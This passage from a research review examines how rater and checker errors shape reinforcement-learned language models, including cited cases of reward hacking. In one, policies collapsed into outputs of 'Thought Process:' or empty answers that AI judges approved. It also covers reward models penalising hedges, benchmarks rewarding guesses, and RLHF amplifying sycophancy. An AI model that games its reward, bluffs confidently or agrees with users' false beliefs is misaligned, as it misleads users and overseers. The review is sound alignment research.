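| Beneficial | A mediocre answer gets a low reward | The model starts out writing it more often than the best answer |

Both harmful errors are false approvals and the beneficial one is a false rejection, so the theory broadly supports the claim that approving a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. The important exception is when raters reject the best answer, because training then does not reward the policy for finding it.

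In the proof, an exploit's maximum safe starting probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an exploit too rare to matter in a short run may matter in a long one.

For simplicity, the theory assumes a linear policy, training on exact averages rather than samples, and a single prompt. The proof about stalling also assumes that the model learns nothing about one answer from learning another, but in real models, answers have a lot in common. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may not hinder progress at all, but if learning it moves the policy away from the best answer, the policy may never get there.

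One test of the idea used Qwen3-1.7B and instructions with two requirements. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other, half points could leave the model meeting only the easy one, while the stricter reward taught it both. But for some pairs, the model learned both requirements quickly with half points and failed without them. Rejecting a mediocre answer can therefore help, but it should not be a general rule for raters.

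### Evidence for a smaller difference

The explanation based on seeking and avoiding doesn't apply to random errors, because they give the model no feature to find. Rad and colleagues tested each kind of random error on its own at a Youden's J of 0.3. The model solved 14.6% of problems after training with only false approvals and 16.0% after training with only false rejections, compared with 20.8% after training with a perfect checker. The difference between the two kinds of error is about eight of the 594 test problems.

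Rad and colleagues say this result supports their theory of late training, but that part of the theory predicts faster progress without false rejections, the opposite of what they found. Their formula for the speed of learning, which depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the scores, fits the result better. At the start, the model solved about 12.8% of problems. A checker that wrongly rejects 70% of good answers would pass about 4% of all answers, all of them correct, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies these rare successes. A checker that wrongly approves 70% of bad answers would pass about 74% of all answers, most of them wrong. If all problems were equally hard, the formula would predict learning 2.3 times as fast with the false rejections as with the false approvals.

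By the same formula, random false approvals do less harm than random false rejections once the model solves more than half of the problems. That could explain why random false rejections hurt OLMo more, since it was solving most of its arithmetic problems by the end. Qwen's results don't fit this explanation, although its two scores were only 1.9 points apart.

Systematic false approvals can be harmless too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short Python exercises from MBPP, a public dataset. One copy trained with the roughly three tests that come with each exercise, which some wrong programs pass. The other trained with about 105 stricter tests per exercise. After 400 steps, the copy with the weaker tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher but scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. Based on the statistical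 analysis, that gap was probably at most 0.75 points.

Some of the extra reward did go to programs that were wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the strict tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the strict tests rose only slightly during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

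The models were small and the training runs were short, although Zhang found no increase in false approvals when training continued to 800 steps. On the new problems whose original tests were weak, the model trained with weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other model. However, five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and the difference didn't clearly reappear in two other model families.

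False approvals by AI judges had much worse results in two experiments where nobody had planted the errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which the judge tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:". In the other, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved.

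The difference is probably how widely a single trick works. A weak test suite accepts different wrong programs for each exercise, so no single habit earns false approval on all of them. If a judge scores a certain opening highly, though, that opening can earn false approval on every question.

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of error harmed a model learning to write code. When they added problems with weak tests, accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write programs that were too slow. When they added problems whose tests were unreliable or failed the official solution, accuracy levelled off early. They attribute this to the model giving up correct methods that the faulty tests had rejected. Since they didn't measure how many errors of each kind they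 had added, the experiment can't show which was worse per error.

False rejections can also be common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used mathematics checker had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% were right. Many differed from the answer key only in wording, formatting or notation. Early in training, the checker rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, although only 35% had no correct answer. The model learned nothing from the questions whose answers were all rejected, because every answer earned zero.

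Xu and colleagues then added a small model to recheck the rejected answers, which raised average accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from a set of problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, where accuracy rose by 10 points. On the three standard tests, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. False rejections therefore did much more harm where the model couldn't express its answer in a form that the checker accepted.

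Egashira and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't learn that subject from the rewards, however long it trains.

### From automatic checkers to human raters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from automatic verifiers, and none of the training experiments above used a reward model trained on human ratings. Gupta and Joshi mostly left such models out of their survey. We therefore have to judge how much of the result applies to human raters by comparing how the two kinds of reward work.

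A policy should also be able to seek out false approvals when it is trained on human feedback. Once a reward model has learned the raters' preference for confident falsehoods, it gives the same answer the same score every time, and the policy can try thousands of answers that no person sees. A confident tone also works on every subject, so it is more like the opening words that fooled the judge than a gap in one exercise's tests.

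Total collapse seems less likely in RLHF, because it normally includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, and Zhang, Rad and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all trained without one. People would also rarely approve an empty answer. Among the planted errors, "Certainly" is the closest to a confident tone, and it caused a plateau. If answers that sound sure are right more often than average, a confident tone has a positive conditional advantage, and rewarding it should produce a model that still gives the right answers it knows but sounds equally sure of everything else. This prediction comes from the arithmetic experiments and needs testing on human ratings.

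The one-sided checker suggests another risk, that raters will forgive errors in only one direction. They may do limited harm if they sometimes forgive an answer for claiming too much and sometimes for claiming too little. But if they forgive only overclaiming, an uncertain model can best avoid a penalty by claiming too much.

We can be less sure that false rejections will do little harm. If a rater dislikes a model's formatting, the model can change it, just as Qwen got around the checker that rejected English. But when a model has no information about someone's birthday, the only good answer is to say so, and a rater who rejects "I'm not sure" will probably also reject "I don't know" and "I can't tell". This is the case with one good answer in 100, where a false rejection removed almost all the good output.

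False rejections also make exploits easier to learn. In the arithmetic task, an exploit that won false approval half the time did not spread, because correct answers earned more reward. When the model can't answer a question, a guess only has to earn more than an abstention. If raters approve 30% of confident guesses and 20% of abstentions, guessing earns more, even though raters reject most guesses. Training can then teach the model to bluff, and the false rejections of abstentions contribute to this as much as the false approvals of guesses.

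## Confident falsehoods and honest uncertainty

Researchers have found evidence that raters overlook errors in confident answers and mark down honest doubt.

### Rater experiments from 2023 and 2024

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive ("as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic") and others cautious ("as if you are unfamiliar with the topic"). One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, another gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive it sounded.

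The instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. By their count, the crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and more of them in assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues admit that their own count isn't strictly unbiased, but stricter checking alone wouldn't make the two counts move in opposite directions.

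Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This is weaker evidence, because good answers may sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues don't settle which causes which. Most of the effect seems to come from lower ratings for cautious answers. Telling a model to be assertive raised its scores slightly, while telling it to be cautious produced the worst-rated answers.

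In a separate analysis of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it far less. One likely reason is that refusals take less effort to spot. On a scale where 1 is perfect, raters' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors. The raters were right to mark these refusals down, since the models could have done the tasks, but the same penalty would be a mistake where a model has no way of knowing the answer.

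Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model directly. They gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Since the reply never named a city, the differences in reward came from the tone:

| Opening words | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
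| Emphatic, such as "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the four datasets used to train the reward model, however, hedged answers won only about 9% less often than plain ones, which corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2. The reward model may therefore have exaggerated the raters' bias. But the openings are sentence fragments, unlike the model's training data, so whole answers may not get such extreme scores.

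The same datasets showed no preference for emphatic certainty. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, and plain answers beat emphatic ones slightly more often than they lost. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones.

### Why it matters that raters dislike hedges

A penalty on hedges is harder to notice than a reward for emphasis, which would fill a model's answers with phrases like "I'm 100% certain" that developers could easily find and discourage. The penalty turns a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think 3 July" into "3 July", which is just as wrong but carries no warning and doesn't sound boastful. In a trivia game designed by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

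The mistake that produces this confident falsehood is therefore partly a false rejection. Teaching raters to distrust phrases like "I'm certain" would not correct it. They would also have to stop marking down justified hedges.

The finding also helps to explain why RLHF would increase emphasis even if raters don't favour it. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to say how certain they were, the versions trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while the versions without it did the opposite. The prompts asked for some expression of certainty, which probably left less room for a plain statement, and the reward model scored emphasis 2.68 points higher than hedges.

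### Do the biases persist?

Developers' reward models have improved a great deal since then, but they still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions from four benchmarks, comparing the reward for an answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it.

They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last. On this view, a small penalty for hedging a right answer is fine unless it becomes so large that an unhedged wrong answer ranks higher. The middle column below shows how much accuracy falls when only the right answer is hedged. The last column shows how often the reward model preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge, which ideally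 would be close to always.

| Reward model | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Hedged falsehood beats plain falsehood, by benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |

The DeBERTa model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested two years earlier, has the smallest penalty of the five. This is partly because it picks the right answer to school arithmetic problems only about half the time, so it has little accuracy to lose. The newer models are more accurate and penalize hedges more, which fits the earlier point that a capable reward model can learn a bias that a crude one does not. Skywork-Llama-8B led a major ranking of reward models at the time, yet on multiple-choice arithmetic it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one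 in nearly three-quarters of cases.

Preferring unhedged answers is somewhat justified on school arithmetic when the reward model can do the sum, because a hedge is not very useful there. But the preference persisted on questions that the reward model itself got wrong, where Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the unhedged version of the right answer between 87% and 100% of the time. The bias isn't inevitable, since in the one clear exception, AllenAI-Llama-8B usually preferred the hedge on a benchmark of plausible wrong answers.

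Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to right and wrong answers. A good reward model would score right answers highest with the "high" label and wrong answers highest with the "low" label. The correlation between the highest-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for DeBERTa.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a related fault. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward models scored a list of generalities higher. If a reward model penalizes hedges and rewards vagueness, a policy can use vague answers to avoid being shown wrong, without expressing uncertainty.

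The evidence that people still have these biases is less direct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty to human raters, citing studies from 2024 and 2026 that found them biased against expressions of uncertainty. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that confident answers may beat cautious ones of similar quality in the site's data, though it gives no measurement.

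In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz received advice from either a person or a language model. The human advisers hedged about 40% more often than the models, and the researchers suggest that quiz-takers trusted the models' confident, emphatic style. They add that this style can backfire when quiz-takers know the advice is wrong. If that also holds for raters, their bias toward confident answers should be strongest on questions they can't answer themselves.

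In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models factual questions, some with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply is to ask which chief. Two of the researchers scored the replies using a rubric that counted such requests as abstentions, but both still marked many of the requests as wrong answers.

The two researchers agreed on 92.5% of the factual replies they both scored, including 19 requests for clarification that both marked wrong. A later audit reclassified 247 of the 1,420 factual replies as abstentions. The researchers had marked some abstentions wrong even though they were studying abstention, and their high agreement hid the mistake.

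Nearly all these tests were in English, and models hedge differently in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges, while 80% of those in Mandarin were emphatic. A reward model that penalized hedges equally in every language would probably change Japanese answers more than Mandarin ones.

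### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*c*. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the guess earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*c*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

Guessing beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, the bar is 50%. A model that maximizes its expected reward will guess if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

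Now suppose raters dislike "I don't know" and take half a point off for it. A guess still scores 2*p* − 1 on average, but it only has to beat −0.5. Guessing therefore scores better when 2*p* > 0.5, so the threshold for *p* falls to 25%.

Suppose instead that raters treat abstentions fairly but approve 40% of confident wrong answers. A wrong guess then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 on average, when it should score −1. Guessing has a positive expected score when *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0, or 1.2*p* > 0.2, so the threshold for guessing falls to about 17%.

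If raters approve 40% of wrong guesses and also penalize abstentions by half a point, a wrong guess earns −0.2 on average and an abstention earns −0.5. Guessing then always scores better than an honest "I don't know", even when the guess is certain to be wrong. Each mistake makes the other matter more, because the half-point penalty for abstaining is smaller than the full point a wrong guess should lose but larger than the 0.2 points it loses on average after the mistaken approvals.

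The last column of this table shows what happens to a model whose guesses are right 30% of the time. It uses the formula for the trained policy with τ = 0.1, a starting model that guesses half the time, and a reward model that gives right and wrong guesses the same average score because it can't distinguish them.

| Raters' mistakes | Wrong guess earns | Abstention earns | Guessing pays above | How often the trained model guesses |
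|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Take 0.5 off abstentions | −1 | −0.5 | 25% | 73% |
| Approve 40% of wrong guesses | −0.2 | 0 | 17% | 83% |
| Both | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0% | 99.9% |

A larger penalty gives some protection. With *c* = 9, the bar starts at 90%, and the same two mistakes together lower it only to 75%. But developers can set *c* only if raters score each answer separately. When raters choose between a guess and "I'm not sure", their choices can't show that a wrong date is nine times as bad as a right date is good.

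Pairwise comparisons have a built-in penalty of 1. If raters always choose the guess when it is right and the abstention when it is wrong, the guess wins a share *p* of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones therefore gives guesses the higher reward once *p* passes 50%. Even without rater error, a model trained on that reward learns to state a date that has a 45% chance of being wrong.

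If raters also choose the guess over the abstention in a share *q* of the cases where the guess is wrong, guessing beats abstaining once its chance of being right exceeds (0.5 − *q*)/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 40%, that threshold is 17% again. At 50% or more, guessing is always the better strategy, and in the birthday example from the start, *q* was above that level, since 60% of the raters picked the false date.

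### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most public tests of language models set *c* to zero. A wrong answer and an abstention both score nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently. They compare two imaginary models that know the same things, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that always guesses ranks higher because a few of its guesses are right by luck.

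Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing falsehoods. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues warn that these graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. On those tests, the model being tested could gain from both kinds of error. This evidence is weaker than the experiments on reward models because it comes from reading the scoring rules, not from measuring the graders' mistakes.

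Benchmarks also affect a model less directly than raters do, since raters' mistakes go straight into the reward. In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI accepts that tests don't themselves cause the falsehoods. Tests matter because developers want high scores and choose their training methods accordingly.

A separate test for made-up facts won't help much, in their view, as long as the famous tests still reward guessing. They would rather change the famous tests, by stating the penalty in each question. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the guessing formula turned around. A bar of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a bar of 90% requires a penalty of 9. (For a bar of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

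Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model will do well with some graders and a bold model with others. If the instructions state it, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. Some human exams work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 journal version by Kalai and colleagues, calls grading with a stated penalty an "open rubric". The same idea could apply to human raters, who will each apply their own penalty if nobody tells them how heavily to penalise a wrong answer.

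In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

The newer models that Sadi and colleagues tested did somewhat better. When a question lacked a key detail, they asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

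Accuracy-only testing should produce this pattern, as Sadi and colleagues say, but other causes could too. Since the guesses were right 48% of the time, guessing would have raised the average score under any penalty below about 0.92, so the guessing doesn't show that the models had learned from tests with no penalty. The wording of the answers is more worrying. Across complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The models hedged only slightly more often in wrong answers to incomplete questions than in wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could easily be chance.

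### The price of abstaining

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) object in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a choice between answering and abstaining is too narrow. Under the guessing threshold, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is low, but it can estimate that chance only roughly for any particular question.

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

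Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Published methods for measuring a model's confidence mostly reach an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At 0.85, the model still loses about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

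This is a drawback of abstention, and it weakens any proposal to reward "I don't know" generously. If raters gave abstentions too much credit, models would withhold much of what they know. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its best answer and hedge when its confidence is low. If it is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers, abstaining on all of them loses about 60 correct answers, while hedging keeps those and warns the user about the other 40.

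The model would hedge if it was likely to give a conflicting answer when asked again. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and it could have hedged without knowing the right date because its answers disagreed. The method can't catch falsehoods that the model repeats every time, and Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge will fix those.

They partly agree with Kalai and colleagues, who also mention hedging and leaving out doubtful details as honest alternatives to "I don't know". But hedging needs a different kind of scoring. If a wrong answer is penalized equally with or without a hedge, the model gains nothing by adding one, and if raters dislike hedges, adding one lowers its score.

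### The case for decisive answers

Some of the raters' dislike of hedges is reasonable. People often want an answer they can act on, and constant qualifications slow them down. They may also take hedging as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual claims, not creative work, and that in a long answer a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain and state the rest plainly. This would avoid the clutter, but people asking short factual questions may still rate a hedged answer unfairly.

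If a model begins every reply with "I may be wrong, but", the hedge doesn't help a reader decide which replies to check. Raters are right to mark down this boilerplate, and a rule that always rewarded hedges would fill answers with it.

Models' actual hedges are only slightly more informative than boilerplate. In Sadi and colleagues' tests, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the AUROC of the wording was 0.56. A user who ignored every hedged answer would have cut the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing a particular phrase changed from one set of questions to another, and so did the ranking of the phrases by accuracy. People also disagree about what hedges mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to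 mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Still, 64% is well above 40%, so a rater who has no time to check an answer is using a real clue when they trust it less because of a hedge. But training on this judgement destroys the clue, because a policy can delete "I think" much more easily than it can learn the right answer, and both changes raise the rating. Once the hedges are gone, raters no longer have that reason to mark the bad answers down, and users get no warning that those answers may be wrong.

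People may also come to like confidence less with experience. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while people who hedge keep more of their listeners' trust. A rater usually sees an answer once and never learns whether it was wrong, so the reward reflects the first impression and not any later loss of trust.

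A rater who sees one answer at a time also can't tell whether a hedge is informative, because that depends on how often the model is right when it hedges and when it doesn't. Training methods that reward calibration avoid this problem by comparing stated confidence with known answers. For a single answer, the rater can still check which claim the hedge applies to. "Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, but I'm not sure of his birthday" shows the user which part to look up, whereas a general warning that AI can make mistakes does not.

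## Ratings that favour agreement with the user

A user who writes "Kalai was born in March, wasn't he?" has told the model which answer they expect. Raters who favour agreement even when the user is wrong systematically make false approvals. A model can easily exploit this error, because people reveal their opinions in questions on every subject.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this bias in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

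"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings contribute to models' tendency to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. The bias was mild, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

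A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions to test Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human preferences. The reward model scored replies that agreed with the misconception higher than short corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparisons were deliberately tough, since each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a similar reward model, and the short corrections gave no reasons.

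Crowdworkers without internet access then compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had asked the question, so they had no opinion of their own to defend. Those who chose the agreeing reply were probably persuaded by a well-written argument for something false.

During reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, the language model became more likely to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes. However, it repeated users' mistakes less often under best-of-N selection with the same reward model.

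### From raters' choices to the model's behaviour

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimisation should increase or reduce agreement with the user. For a prompt that reveals a false belief, it sorts the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

Their measure of rater bias uses only mixed pairs, which contain one reply of each kind. If *P* is the share of raters who would pick the agreeing reply in a given pair, the bias is

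*B* = average over mixed pairs of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The Bradley–Terry formula turns each of these log-odds into a difference in reward between the two replies. Averaging those differences over all mixed pairs gives the mean reward gap, which is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If the raters' choices fit the formula exactly, this gap equals *B*. Comparisons between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, don't affect the gap.

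Rewards may not fit people's real choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which *B* is 0.316, a bias towards agreement, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.066. They also prove that the rewards favour agreement when *B* is positive and large compared with the error in the fit.

The next step is from reward to behaviour. Let *A* be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

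Cov(*A*, e^(*r*/τ)) / (average of e^(*r*/τ))

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's replies. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement increases if agreeing replies tend to have larger values of e^(*r*/τ). This follows from the formula for the trained policy, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(*r*/τ).

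If raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correction 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is ln(60/40), or 0.405. When τ is 1, agreeing replies get a multiplier of 1.5 and corrections get 1. If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing the covariance by the average multiplier gives a rise of 9.1 percentage points, to 39.1%.

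If we measure optimisation pressure as 1/τ, the pressure here was 1. With the raters' 60–40 preference unchanged, the model agrees with false beliefs 76.5% of the time at a pressure of 5 and 96.1% of the time at 10.

The factor 0.3 × 0.7 in the covariance means the starting model matters too. A model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood produces few agreeing replies for training to reward, so modest pressure changes little.

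This example assumes that all agreeing replies have the same reward, as do all corrections. Under that assumption, best-of-N selection doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.001 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.405. The reward model selects an agreeing reply whenever the candidates include one, which happens 76% of the time with four candidates and 94% with eight.

### When a few strong preferences outweigh many mild ones

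In practice, rewards vary within each group, so knowing which kind of reply raters usually pick isn't enough to tell which kind the reward favours on average. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. A 60% preference contributes 0.405 to the average, while a 99% preference contributes 4.595, more than eleven times as much. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can choose agreement in nearly all mixed pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction on average, if they reject a few of the agreeing replies strongly enough.

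Suppose each pair contains one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose it in 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so the mean reward gap favours correction.

The mean gap settles the direction of change only when the pressure is low. At higher pressure, it matters why raters felt so strongly about the tenth pair. They may have seen an unusually bad agreeing reply, perhaps one that praised the user absurdly, or an unusually good correction. This table shows how often the trained model agrees with the false belief in each case, starting from 30%:

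| Raters' preferences | *B* | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement wins 60% of the time in every pair | 0.405 | 39.1% | 76.5% | 96.1% |
| As above, but one agreeing reply in ten is terrible | −0.095 | 36.7% | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| As above, but one correction in ten is excellent | −0.095 | 3.9% | about 0% | about 0% |

In the middle row, the model stops writing the terrible replies and agrees in the ordinary way instead. Agreement falls, as the mean gap predicts, but only at pressures below about 0.1 and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the last row, the model learns to write the excellent correction. Punishing crude flattery therefore does little to prevent sycophancy if raters still mildly prefer polite flattery. Rewarding excellent corrections can prevent sycophancy entirely, provided the model sometimes writes them.

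### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory on factual questions, using prompts that Sharma and colleagues had designed. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

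On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had a higher average reward than the correcting ones. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, so larger models were no better within the range of sizes tested.

Next, they split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to replies from a separate model. As N grew, the model agreed with users more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The theory predicts this pattern. It may also explain the mixed results from 2023, since the same reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

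They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, but tested only one such pair. The model was more sycophantic afterwards across the full set of prompts, even though the measured rewards favoured correction on most of them. This is consistent with the theory, because the change on each prompt also depends on the size of the reward gap and on how often the model agreed to begin with.

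The figure of 30–40% is less certain than the best-of-N result. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to tone. The experiments on hedging showed that reward models can be very sensitive to tone. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error for the model to correct.

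The experiments also start with finished reward models. They show that a reward gap predicts behaviour, but they don't measure the human choices behind the gap, so the link from *B* to the reward depends on the proof.

### Rating answers to one's own questions

Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because they find agreement kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also hold the same false belief and think the agreeing reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues point out that this second reason should be most common when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who writes a mistaken question usually believes the mistake. They conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, but they haven't tested this.

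*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Meta researchers (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), offers some indirect evidence. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column below covers false or unfounded claims about morals and relationships. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

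| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

The results for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture. Users who came to Chatbot Arena with their own questions strongly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. But across all claims, the bias was largest in HH-RLHF. The datasets also have different questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain the differences in ratings. A proper test would have the same answers rated by the person who asked the question and by someone who didn't.

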